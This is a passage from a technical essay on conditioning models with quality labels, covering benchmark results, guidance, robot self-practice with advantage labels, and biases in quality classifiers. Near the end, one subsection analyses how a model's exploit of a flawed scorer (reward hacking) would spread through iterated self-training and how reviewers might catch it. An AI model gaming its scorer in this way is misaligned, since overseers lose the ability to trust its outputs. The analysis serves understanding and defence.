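Many of the published gains were measured with the label that did best on that test. In the experiments on mathematics or code alone, the reported gain of 9.2 points on HumanEval was measured with "[medium-low]". With "[high]", the label a user would naturally choose, the gain was 0.4 points. The choice mattered little on MATH, where the best label gained 10.1 points and "[high]" gained 9.6.

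For the written critiques, Cui and colleagues tried candidate phrases on the tests themselves: 27 for mathematics, 23 for code, and all 50 for the general blend. In the comparison of coding errors, they also used the training stage at which each label scored highest. The ordinary model had the same choice of labels, which makes the comparison fairer. But the labelled model's scores vary more from label to label, so picking the highest score favours it. Choosing the label on a separate set of problems would have avoided this.

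A better prompt also helped the ordinary model. With a well-chosen critique before each question, its average rose from 46.8 to 49.6 and its MATH score from 39.6 to 48.7, though it had never trained on critiques. This reduced the average lead of the model trained with grades from 6.3 points to 3.5. The model trained with critiques did better still, averaging 55.7, but its MATH score of 46.5 was below the ordinary model's score with a critique.

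When the researchers graded every document in the blend, the average was 53.2, almost the same as when they graded only the two collections. But the GSM8K score rose from 29.7 to 68.5, which accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain. The blend includes the practice problems published with GSM8K, and Cui and colleagues think this probably strengthened the label's effect. Without GSM8K, the average rises only from 49.3 to 51.1.

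They also had to change the MBPP test. On the original version, the model scored 49.6 without a label and 21.8 with "[high]". The labelled model tended to use long, descriptive function names instead of the ones the tests call, and 58% of its programs had the wrong name, compared with 4% without a label. When the name was right, 54% of its programs passed, compared with 50% without a label. The revised test supplies the first line of the function, including its name, and all the other MBPP scores use this version.

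Cui and colleagues treat the original result as a flaw in the test. That is partly fair, since most of the misnamed programs failed because of the name. But the original prompt included an example call with the required name, so the model's output followed the conventions of highly graded code at the expense of part of its instructions. A programmer who asked for a function to fit an existing system would have the same problem.

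No independent group appears to have published a replication of Introspective Training.

### Stronger starting models and finetuning

The researchers also applied the method to a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. They trained it further on mathematics for the first two tests in the table and on code for the other two:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
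|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| After ordinary extra training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| After extra training with labels | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

The extra training made the model worse at mathematics. The labels made the decline smaller, but the labelled model still did worse than the original. On HumanEval, the labelled model scored 11 points higher than the original, but on MBPP it scored about four points lower.

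An earlier checkpoint of the same model, taken after 12 trillion tokens, benefited more. Training with labels raised all four of its scores, and its HumanEval score of 65.8 passed the 59.0 that the model reached after 18 trillion tokens of general training. However, its GSM8K score of 84.2 was well below the later checkpoint's 92.1. The labels seem to help most when the model can still learn from the additional data.

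These results also limit the paper's claim that training with labels reaches levels that other training cannot. The paper compared the two on a fixed collection of documents, which the smaller models went through up to 16 times. Ordinary training levelled off on that collection, while training with labels continued to improve. More or better data can raise the ordinary model past that level, as happened in mathematics with the 18-trillion-token checkpoint.

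The gains were small when labels were used in finetuning on example conversations, which developers usually do before releasing a model. On three finetuning datasets, labels raised the average from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0, and from 43.7 to 45.4. Grades based on comparing documents in pairs raised the last figure to 46.1. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to finetuning data being more uniform in quality.

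Even these gains may come partly from pretraining, because the models finetuned with labels had also been pretrained with them. The labelled model led by 6.3 points before finetuning and by about one or two afterwards. These leads come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but finetuning may teach an ordinary model much of what the label had provided.

### What the labels cost

Quality labels vary widely in how much compute they require. Web addresses need almost none because they come with the documents. The scores in the two studies by Fan and colleagues came from a classifier that takes little compute to run and was trained on about 400,000 pages graded by a large model. Gao and colleagues spent about 1,500 GPU hours having an 8-billion-parameter model write a topic for every document, roughly what it took to pretrain their 1.6-billion-parameter model. The topics worked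 no better than the web addresses.

Cui and colleagues report that ordinary training needs up to 2.8 times as much computation to match their method, a figure that includes the judge's computation. By the operation counts given earlier, processing a token with the judge takes about 13% as much computation as training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on it, if we count only the judge's 3 billion active parameters. If we count all 30 billion, it takes about 133%. The two graded collections make up about 15% of the blend's distinct text, so processing them once adds 2% or 20% to the training computation. Generating the judge's written output adds more, particularly if it includes long reasoning.

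"Up to 2.8 times" is the best result among the four mathematics and programming tests. On the general blend, ordinary training needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as much computation to match the labelled model in programming, and never matched it in mathematics. A quarter of the way through that training, the two methods were about equal on general knowledge. Most of the advantage depends on supplying the label, so these ratios are not evidence that the model learned the underlying skills two or three times faster.

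### Whether the judge passes on its own knowledge

Some of the improvement may come from the judge's knowledge, since the judge is a capable model. Accuracy is one of the things it grades, so its grades can indicate which solutions are sound, even though a five-level grade carries at most 2.3 bits, too little to state a fact. A small model trained on millions of these grades could learn to recognise correct solutions better than it would from the documents alone.

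Critiques can convey more information than grades. In one published example, the critique is that an algebra exercise never specifies a denominator. The loss includes the critique, so the model also trains directly on the judge's sentences. This resembles distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's outputs, and may explain some of the critiques' advantage over grades.

The model's score without a label suggests that little of this knowledge spread to its ordinary behaviour. To isolate the judge's contribution, researchers could shuffle the grades between documents, or use a judge no stronger than the model being trained. They could also use the judge's computation to write new training text instead of grading old text. Cui and colleagues report none of these comparisons. Their accounting also leaves out the judge's training. This is reasonable if anyone can download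 the judge, but the omission matters if a developer wants to improve a model already better than any available judge.

They tested filtering by training separate models on mathematics documents from only the top grade, the top two grades, and the top three. The model trained on only the top grade eventually got worse as it repeated the same documents, and adding lower grades improved the results. This supports keeping weaker documents in the corpus, but it does not fully separate the effect of labels from that of filtering, because every filtered model was trained with labels.

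### Average accuracy and rare answers

The tests in these studies mostly measure how often a single attempt is correct, so excellent outputs, which a model almost never produces, hardly affect the score. If a label raises the chance of such an output from one in a million to one in 50,000, the score barely changes, but a label that prevents crashes in easy programs can raise it by several points.

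Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to detect correct answers that the model rarely produces. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatic checks, warns that the scores for one attempt and for many attempts can move in opposite directions.

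Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems 60% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Its single-attempt score is 30.5%, and with 256 attempts it solves about 96% of the problems. Now suppose a label raises the first probability to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%. The single-attempt score, which is the usual benchmark, rises to 40%, but the share solved in 256 attempts falls to 61% because the model solves fewer of the hard problems.

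None of the studies of pretraining labels described here reports success over many attempts. Cui and colleagues drew 20 samples for every HumanEval and MBPP problem, enough to calculate pass@20, but published only the average success rate. Their top grade covered about 3.5% of one code collection, so its lift could be at most about 29. A lift that large could not have appeared on HumanEval, because the model already solved 37.5% of the problems without a label, so its success rate could rise at most 2.7-fold. With the "[high]" label, the rate fell to 36.0%.

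Labels showed no sign of helping more as problems got harder. The hardest tests after finetuning were two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a set of contest programming problems. The ordinary models solved between about 5% and 29% of the problems on these tests. Across the three tests and the three finetuning datasets, labels raised the score three times, lowered it five times and left it unchanged once. The average change was 0.1 points. These scores are noisy because the AIME has few problems.

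AlphaCode (2022) is still the most direct evidence on whether quality labels help when a model gets many attempts at each problem. The benefit of training with correctness labels nearly vanished at a million samples per problem. If the labels had made correct solutions to the hardest problems much more common, the benefit should have persisted.

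## Producing outputs better than any in the labelled data

A quality label leads a model to imitate its better training examples. Whether the model can also surpass them depends on which of four results "better than the data" refers to.

A labelled dataset might contain 1,000 solutions to a two-part task in which each part earns up to 10 points. In 900 of them, each part earns 4. Another 50 begin with opening X, which earns 9, and finish with an ending that earns 3. The last 50 begin with opening Y, which earns 3, and finish with an ending that earns 9. The average total is 8.4 and the highest is 12.

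| Result | Total score | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the average example | 12 | The label "12" |
| Combining parts of different examples | 18 | Opening X followed by the strong ending |
| Extrapolating to an unseen label | 20 | Two parts that earn 10, which no example contains |
| Adding new data | 13 at first | A lucky attempt, such as X with an ordinary ending, a label for it, and more training |

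Ordinary conditioning achieves the first result. If a model has learned the labels exactly, it scores 12 every time it gets the label "12", compared with an average of 8.4 without a label. It never scores 13 with that label, because no solution labelled "12" scored 13.

### Combining parts of different examples

A label for the total score is a poor guide to which parts to combine. For example, a model might condition on the points still to be earned, as Decision Transformer does, but have the current stage of the task as its only other input. In its training data, opening X earns 9 points and is followed by a weak ending worth 3, while opening Y earns 3 and is followed by a strong ending worth 9. The data therefore pair both openings with a target of 12, the weak ending with 3, and the strong ending with 9. These pairs would be the same if Y were worth 9 and came before the weak ending,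 and X were worth 3 and came before the strong one, so the model has no reason to prefer X when a user asks for 18. If it picks X and Y equally often and always adds the strong ending, it averages 15.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this limit in *Free from Bellman Completeness*. For any return-conditioned method that uses only the current situation, they construct a task and a dataset on which the method's return is at least 0.5 below the best possible, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The task has no randomness, and the data include every action in every situation.

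A longer memory does not remove the problem. In the example, every solution that opens with X ends weakly, so a model that conditions on the opening learns to follow X with a weak ending. Zhou and colleagues show that a decision transformer with any length of memory can fail to combine parts.

Dynamic programming can combine parts of different attempts, but it builds estimates on other estimates, and this can fail if the network cannot represent the intermediate ones. In one family of tasks that Zhou and colleagues constructed, a two-layer value network has to grow in proportion to the number of situations, while a return-conditioned policy of fixed size is enough if the data contain optimal attempts.

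They remedy this by simulating the missing attempts. They train one model to predict how the environment responds to actions and another to imitate the choices in the data, then run the two together and train the return-conditioned policy on the simulated attempts. In the example, the imitating model would choose X 5% of the time and the strong ending 5% of the time, so one simulated solution in 400 would combine them. 100,000 simulations would produce about 250 solutions worth 18 points, so asking for 18 would then be ordinary conditioning. The method beat both plain return conditioning and dynamic programming on several simulated robot tasks.

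The calculation assumes that any ending fits any opening. This is plausible for a robot that can reach the same position by two routes, but the end of one proof rarely completes another. Simulation also takes far more computation as the number of parts grows. With ten parts, each at its best 5% of the time, only one simulated solution in ten trillion would have every part at its best.

### Asking for a score that no example earned

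"Decision Transformer" tested extrapolation and found that it sometimes worked. In the Atari game Seaquest, for instance, it helped to ask the model for a higher score than any in the training data.

Extrapolation works by continuing a trend. Suppose a robot's recorded attempts range from 10 to 20 folded shirts an hour, and the faster attempts involve quicker arm movements. A model asked for 25 can move the arms even faster. At some speed the gripper will start to drop the cloth, but the recorded attempts don't show what that speed is. Any error in the model's estimate of the trend also grows as the request gets further from the data.

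Numerical labels at least let a user request a score higher than any in the labelled data. Introspective Training uses five verbal grades, and a user can't request anything above "high". A model asked for quality it hasn't seen may also only imitate it, for example by writing a proof that has the style of a great one but contains a false step.

### Guidance

Guidance strengthens an existing label instead of asking for a new one. Let π₀(x) be the model's probability of an output x without a label, and π(x | g) its probability with the label g. Guidance raises the ratio of the two to a power β:

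π_β(x) ∝ π₀(x) × [π(x | g) / π₀(x)]^β

A β of 0 gives the unlabelled model and a β of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Higher values exaggerate whatever the label changes. By Bayes' rule the ratio equals P(g | x) / P(g), and P(g) is the same for every output, so:

π_β(x) ∝ π₀(x) × P(g | x)^β

RLHF has the same optimum as guidance when the reward is ln P(g | x) and the KL penalty is weakened to match the guidance strength. With a noisy judge, guidance can therefore also exceed the maximum lift possible with a single label.

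*Guidance* (Dieleman, 2022) derives the formula for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. One model can supply both probabilities if its developers leave out the label for some training examples, typically 10–20%. Dieleman reports that guidance greatly improves the quality of images and how well they match the request, but greatly reduces their variety.

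Sometimes the output fully determines the label, as when a program passes or fails a fixed set of tests. P(g | x) is then always 1 or 0, so exact guidance over whole outputs adds nothing to ordinary conditioning.

Language models, however, would apply guidance one token at a time, while the outcome is still uncertain. In the earlier example of two-part documents, half the openings are safe, with a 90% chance of a good ending, and half are ambitious, with a 10% chance. Conditioning on a good document produces an ambitious one 10% of the time. With step-by-step guidance and a β of 2, the odds of a safe opening become 0.9² to 0.1², and the ambitious share falls to 1.2%. Every document is good in both cases, so guidance only makes good documents with unpromising openings rarer. This makes excellent outputs more common if they tend to start well, but rarer if they tend to have unpromising openings.

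Dieleman suspected that guidance works so well for images because it acts on the whole image at once. After a reader corrected him, he acknowledged that each step acts on a partly noisy version of the image, which casts doubt on that explanation.

Guidance also cannot produce an output that has zero probability under the unlabelled model. It can do harm where the probabilities are tiny, because the ratio of two poor estimates is unreliable and a high β magnifies the error. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem in a robot model, where a high β can push actions to the edge of their learned range and make movements too aggressive. The paper recommends a β of only 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance is useful, uses 1 by default, and relies mainly on a stricter standard for the label.

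### Labelling a robot's own practice

The robot model π∗0.6 ("pi-star 0.6"), from the company Physical Intelligence, is a detailed test of adding new labelled data. It controls two robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. Its training method, RECAP, labels short stretches of movement by whether they bring the task closer to completion than expected.

After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A separate value model learns to predict, from the images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success, with failure counting as a very long delay. To judge a movement, the system compares the prediction before it with the one 50 steps later. If the prediction falls from 400 steps to 320 over that period, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of 30.

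If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive" before the action. Otherwise it includes "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds, and at run time the system supplies the positive text. The text is missing from 30% of training examples, which also allows guidance.

With this label, a model can combine parts of different attempts. In the two-part example, suppose the value model's only input is the stage the solution has reached. It predicts 8.4 points at the start and 4.2 more after any opening. Opening X then has an advantage of 9 + 4.2 − 8.4 = 4.8, while Y has −1.2. The strong ending also has an advantage of 4.8, and every other part has a negative one. If the trained model gets the positive label for each part, it chooses X and then the strong ending, although no example contains both.

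The calculation depends on scoring each part separately. But during pretraining, Amin and colleagues use an estimate that takes less compute, which subtracts the value model's prediction from the result of the whole attempt. X and Y would then both have an advantage of 12 − 8.4 = 3.6, so they would get the same label.

Pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, with the threshold set so that about 30% of the data for each task counted as positive. The team then finetuned the model on demonstrations of a single task, all labelled positive, and let the robot practise. In later rounds, about 40% of its own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts the share was only 10%, because the demonstrations had taught the robot to fold reliably but slowly. The maximum lift is 3.3 for a 30% share, 2.5 for 40% and 10 for 10%, but this limit applies to each short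 movement, and small improvements can add up over the many movements in a task.

After each round, the team added the new attempts to the data and retrained both models, starting each time from the pretrained versions to avoid drift. Throughput, the number of successful tasks per hour, more than doubled for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, compared with the same model finetuned on demonstrations alone. The failure rate fell by about half. In one run, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

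| Task | New attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300, without human corrections | Throughput up by 50% |
| Box assembly | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Throughput doubled, after a drop in the first round |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

These comparisons are only with earlier versions of the robot. They show that practice improved the policy, but not that it surpassed the best demonstrations by human operators.

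### What the label adds to practice and corrections

Each round of RECAP combines a label with new experience and, for some tasks, human corrections. To isolate the label's effect, Amin and colleagues trained two alternatives on the same T-shirt and shorts folding data. One was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which gives better actions more weight during imitation. The other was a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but worked slowly, and PPO stayed stable only with very small updates.

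The comparison favours labels, but it has weaknesses. Both alternatives started from a model that had never trained with advantage labels, so some of the gap may come from pretraining. PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, but here it learned from a fixed dataset. On the other hand, the alternatives trained on data that a RECAP policy had collected, which was probably better than what they would have collected themselves.

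Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFT*, test labelling against filtering more closely. They trained a humanoid robot through the finetuning service for Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device, which accepts training examples but gives no access to the model's parameters. They added labels to those examples as extra tokens. A reward model built from 100 human comparisons scored each stretch of movement. A stretch counted as positive if it ranked in the top 30% of those that began in a similar-looking situation.

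After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, success rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate between hands. When Chen and colleagues instead kept only the best 30% of whole attempts, results on the first two tasks were similar, but success on the plate task reached only about 84%. They attribute the difference to the good movements in failed attempts, which are common on a hard task and which filtering discards. However, one method labelled short stretches and the other selected whole attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the negative examples. Filtering short stretches would have done so.

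By the end, the robot had learned to turn a box before grasping it and to retry a failed insertion, neither of which appears in the demonstrations. But it had trained on its own attempts, so these behaviours probably first occurred there by chance and the label then made them common. The starting model mattered a great deal. With the same procedure, π0.5, an older open model from Physical Intelligence, improved from 5% to only 30% on the plate task.

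New experience can greatly improve a policy even when the labelling method stays the same. The T-shirt results in the table came from practice without corrections. In *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot policy trained with advantage labels improved more when new attempts were added to the training data sooner. Updating the policy eight times as often, with the same total number of training steps, raised its average success rate by 32.8 percentage points. Yu and colleagues collected no new corrections in the last stage.

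Corrections are less reliably useful. RECAP labels every human correction positive, which assumes that the operator always acts well. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, challenges that assumption for humanoid robots, whose many joints make them hard to take over mid-mistake. Operators often hesitated or pulled the hands back first, and a policy trained to imitate their corrections did worse than one trained on the original demonstrations alone. ROVE's value model therefore penalises the period before the operator makes progress, and ROVE gives a positive label only to movements with a high estimated advantage. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster.

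Simple labels can work if corrections are collected differently. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), an operator returns the robot to an earlier point in the task and demonstrates an alternative to what it did next. The method labels the robot's version negative and the human's positive, without using a value model. The resulting policy succeeded in 70% of attempts to plug in an Ethernet cable, more than RECAP achieved with the same data. The operator does not have to rescue a movement that is already failing, which may explain why labelling every human correction positive did less harm here than in the humanoid experiments.

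### Passing the gains to a general model

Physical Intelligence has since used quality labels to train a single model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), on human demonstrations, failed attempts, and attempts by policies that had already improved through reinforcement learning. The labels give each attempt's length, its overall quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment. At run time, the user can ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 without mistakes.

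Without further training for a particular task, the general model π0.7 matched specialised models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as making espresso. Its training data included attempts by such models, so it was mainly imitating the best examples in a mixed collection. Reinforcement learning had already produced the better behaviour, and the labels let π0.7 learn it from data that also contained much worse attempts.

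Other results look more like combination. π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a new task for it, while a person gave it spoken-style instructions for each step. It also folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which it had no laundry training data, and did as well as expert operators on their first tries with that robot. These results can't be credited to the quality labels alone, because Ai and colleagues also gave the model generated images of the next goal and more detailed instructions.

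Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers finetune the company's latest models on their own data. The humanoid experiments with Google's service suggest that customers could use such a service to label data and retrain repeatedly, because the label is just part of the training example.

### Repeated success conditioning

Russo describes the general procedure as iterated success conditioning. Each round freezes the current policy, collects attempts from it, and keeps the successes. It then trains a copy of the policy for N steps to imitate them, and the copy becomes the current policy for the next round. With N equal to 1, this is the REINFORCE algorithm. A larger N gets more training from each batch of attempts, which saves effort when attempts are hard to collect, as they are with real robots.

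One round of conditioning may improve the policy only slightly, but repeated rounds can improve it a lot. On the gambling machine whose arms pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, each exact round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. After 110 rounds, the policy pulls that arm 90% of the time. For a single choice like this, k rounds of conditioning have the same effect as guidance with a β of k.

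If the output fully determines the label, a second round with the same standard adds nothing because every output already passes, so the standard has to rise. Suppose that in each round the label goes to the best 5% of current outputs, and the scorer always ranks excellent outputs highest. If excellent outputs start at one in a million, they become 20 times as common in each of the first four rounds, reaching 16%, and make up all outputs after the fifth. The ceiling on lift still applies in each round, but it is measured against the outputs of the previous round rather than the original distribution.

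That calculation assumes unlimited samples. If each round has only 10,000 outputs, the first will probably contain no excellent ones. The procedure can then succeed only if the good outputs lead the model towards excellent ones through slight improvements each round. Russo notes that success conditioning has no forced exploration. If the policy settles on one way of acting, its attempts no longer differ in ways that would earn different labels, and progress stops. In the π∗0.6 experiments, new behaviour likewise came only from random variation in the policy and from human intervention.

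### What can spread when the base distribution moves

A model trained once on labelled human work imitates the better examples of that work. In online generative modelling, developers also add the model's own attempts to the data, so it imitates earlier versions of itself as well, and the mixture changes every round. Supporters hope this approach will be safer than direct reward maximisation. If the model finds a harmful way to earn a high score, the behaviour is rare at first and should spread gradually, which gives people time to notice it and give it a lower score.

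How quickly an exploit spreads depends on how selective the label is. Suppose the best 5% of 10,000 attempts get the top label, and one of those 500 earned the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. A model that learns the frequencies exactly will repeat the exploit in 0.2% of the next 10,000 attempts, or 20 times. All 20 enter the new top 500, so the rate rises to 4%. The next pool contains 400 exploits, which make up 80% of the top group, and in the pool after that they fill it completely.

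The exploit could also spread faster, because a capable model might generalise from a single example and repeat it at a higher rate than it appears in the data. A user who asks for the highest score so far, instead of the top 5%, removes the delay, because only the exploit has that score.

One proposed safeguard is to keep a fixed share of human examples in the training data. In this calculation, making half of every pool human hardly helps, because the exploits outscore the human examples and still fill the top group three rounds after the first exploit appears. Reserving half the places in the top group for human work would limit exploits to half of the model's outputs, but it would also slow real improvements.

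Inspecting the top group is more promising. When 20 of its 500 examples are exploits, a random check of 100 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would still have to recognise the exploit, which is difficult if it works by making bad results look good.

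## What the quality labels select for

A model conditioned on a quality label reproduces the labeller's standard, whatever it is, because the labels are the model's only evidence of what the developer meant by "good". In Bayes' rule, the labeller's judgement enters only through P(t | x), the probability that it gives text x the label t. Two labellers that assign the same labels for different reasons therefore train the same model.

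Repeated sampling selects among outputs at generation, whereas conditioning selects earlier, when the labeller sorts the training text. Conditioning still optimises for an objective, set by whoever or whatever assigned the labels, even though no scorer runs at generation.

Labellers define quality in very different ways, so "good" would mean something different under each definition. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining corpora, examines 16 automatic filters. Some are classifiers that predict toxicity or measure how closely a document resembles chosen sources such as Wikipedia. Others use the predictability of the wording or have a language model rate the text.

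The word "good" also doesn't specify how strict the label is. It could cover the best half of a corpus or the best thousandth, and training would run the same way. Strictness matters because some labeller faults that do little harm with a lenient label do a great deal with a strict one.

### Confident answers and correct answers

Suppose a judge model grades a large collection of answers, half of which are correct. It gives every correct answer 2 points. It also adds or subtracts style points for each answer, depending on how confident the answer sounds. The style points follow a bell curve with an average of zero.

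Wrong answers may vary more in style than correct ones, because they include both hesitant guesses and confident bluffs. In the table's middle column, the standard deviation of the style points is 2 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones. In the last column, it is 2 for both.

| Answers that get the label | Share correct if wrong answers vary more in style | Share correct if both vary equally |
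|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Top half | 75% | 69% |
| Top 20% | 74% | 82% |
| Top 5% | 62% | 90% |
| Top 1% | 35% | 95% |
| Top 0.1% | 4% | 97% |

In the middle column, a label for the top 5% is still useful, though a label for the top third would do better, with about 76% of answers correct. A model that had learned a label for the top 0.1% exactly would answer wrongly 96% of the time when given that label, compared with 50% of the time with no label.

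The reversal happens because correctness adds a fixed 2 points, while confidence has no upper limit. An answer needs about 5.8 points to reach the top 0.1%. A wrong answer needs all 5.8 from style, which is 2.9 standard deviations above the average for wrong answers. A correct answer needs only 3.8 from style, but that is 3.8 standard deviations above the average for correct answers, which is about 25 times as rare.

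The judge uses the same scoring rule in both columns, but in the last column a stricter label always helps. Whether a bias towards style is harmful therefore depends on which answers fall at the extreme end of the judge's scale, and the judge's accuracy over the whole corpus is a poor guide to which answers those are.

### Which faults grow as the label gets stricter

A labeller makes random errors when its verdict varies for reasons unrelated to the text's quality. Human annotators often disagree, for example. The order in which a judge model sees two documents can also change its verdict, so Cui and colleagues randomised the order in their pairwise comparisons. Random errors limit how much the label can improve a model's output, especially when excellent documents are rare. But they do not favour any particular kind of bad text, so a stricter label usually still improves the output, unless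 some texts have unusually erratic scores. Developers can reduce random errors by averaging several verdicts.

Averaging does not remove a judge's bias towards a feature that correlates with quality, such as a confident tone, a formal register or a particular source, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. The model then learns the feature along with the quality. As the table shows, the harm can grow with strictness until it outweighs the label's benefit.

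A different problem arises when the text is too hard for the judge to grade reliably. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 proofs attempt a very hard theorem, and 80 of those 100 contain flaws too subtle for the judge to find. If the judge gives its top grade to ambitious proofs with no visible flaw, a label for the top 1% could cover exactly these 100 proofs, of which only 20 are sound. Asking the judge again would not help. Stricter labels tend to make this problem worse when the highest grades go to the most ambitious work, because the judge is least reliable on that work.

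*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering removes minority dialects and languages with little online text, partly because language identification tools are unreliable on them.

### What quality classifiers measure

Many developers score web text with a classifier trained to recognise sources they trust. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3. Their version uses words and short phrases to estimate whether a document came from a general crawl of the web or from Wikipedia, books and popular web pages.

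They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with other features held constant. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5.

Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher. Each effect was modest (doubling local home values was associated with a rise of 1 point), and all the school and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. But these effects add up, and they favour the kinds of writers already common in the reference sources.

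The filter was much worse at measuring what a reader might call quality. Gururangan and colleagues compared about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets with 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference in scores. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Answers to a question about advertising scored 67 points higher than answers to the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

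If a developer turned these scores into labels, some of the bias would matter less than it does in a filter. A user who asks for an essay about travel has already chosen the subject, so the label could not steer the model towards advertising. The label would still influence length, pronouns and register, but it would do little for accuracy, which the scores barely reflect.

Quality scores are also a poor substitute for a safety label. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested filters based on similarity to high-quality documents and found that most of the toxic content passed through them.

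### Why a high score can mean unusual text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why a strict cutoff can lead away from the very texts that define quality. A classifier that separates reference text from web text perfectly ranks each document x by the ratio:

p_reference(x) / p_web(x)

A document can therefore score highly because it resembles the reference set or because it is unlike the ordinary web. Suppose encyclopedic prose makes up 40% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while exam questions make up 2% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. The ratio of reference share to web share is then 4 for encyclopedic prose and 200 for exam questions. If documents within each type are alike, a strict label goes to exam questions first, even though they are a small part of the reference set.

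To see how this affects training, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web text, using several reference sets and always enough text to avoid repetition. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for two of the reference sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages. When the reference set was mathematical, accuracy on the science questions also fell at the strictest cutoff, apparently because the selected documents were too specialised.

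Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality. Training is imperfect, so a model trained on clean text can sometimes predict dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself. If a score measures quality, models trained on higher-scoring text should have this advantage over models trained on lower-scoring text. When the researchers made a corpus dirtier by shuffling the tokens in some of its documents, models trained on the cleaner versions mostly had the advantage. Models trained on text with higher classifier scores did not, and the researchers conclude that the scores are closer to a measure of style or subject.

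That test may be too demanding, because even an excellent textbook may not help a model predict forum posts. Selecting documents by their classifier scores also raised benchmark accuracy, but the selected documents resembled the benchmarks, which may explain part of the gain.

The paper recommends using such filters to remove bad text at scale rather than to pick out a tiny "golden" subset. Consistent with this, Gururangan and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which aggressive filtering with the GPT-3 method made models worse at downstream tasks. A label for the top 0.1% would depend on the classifiers' highest scores, which seem to be their least reliable.

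### A general rubric applied to code

A language model with a written rubric can judge text on more than its resemblance to Wikipedia, but the rubric may suit some kinds of text better than others. In Introspective Training, the judge model also graded code with a rubric for general writing. When Cui and colleagues trained a model on code with the judge's critiques, its score rose on HumanEval but fell from 49.6 to 47.5 on MBPP.

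Cui and colleagues attribute the fall to their rubric, which they designed for general text rather than for a program's correctness, modular structure or efficient algorithms. This plausibly explains part of the fall, because a well-explained program can earn praise for its style and educational value and still return the wrong result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since the same critiques raised the HumanEval score by about 10 points. A direct test would be to regrade the same code with a rubric written for programmers and retrain the model. Cui and colleagues list better rubrics for particular subjects as future work.

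### When "masterpiece" means popular

Makers of anime image generators often publish exact definitions of their quality labels, which makes it easy to see what the labels select for. The documentation for Laxhar Lab's *NoobAI XL 0.77* defines each tag by an image's rank in the training data, and so does the documentation for Cagliostro Research Lab's *Animagine XL 3.1*:

| Tag | Laxhar Lab, percentile | Cagliostro Research Lab, percentile |
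|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | Above 95 | Above 95 |
| best quality | 85–95 | 85–95 |
| great quality | – | 75–85 |
| good quality | 60–85 | 50–75 |
| normal quality | 30–60 | 25–50 |
| low quality | – | 10–25 |
| worst quality | 30 or below | 10 or below |

The "masterpiece" tag covers one image in 20, so it can make any kind of image at most 20 times as common. "Worst quality" covers three times as many images in one model as in the other, which a user could not guess from the label.

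Laxhar Lab ranks images by popularity. It adjusts the popularity figures for differences between sources and content ratings, then reduces them for older images, with the stated aim of following users' recent preferences. The tag therefore selects for pictures that were recently popular on the image sites in the training data. The model's users may want that, but an unfashionable picture could miss the top grade even if it is very well drawn.

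Both developers recommend starting a prompt with both "masterpiece" and "best quality". The tags' percentile ranges do not overlap, so presumably no training image had both. The combination may still work because the two groups of images have a lot in common, but the model has to extrapolate from each tag separately.

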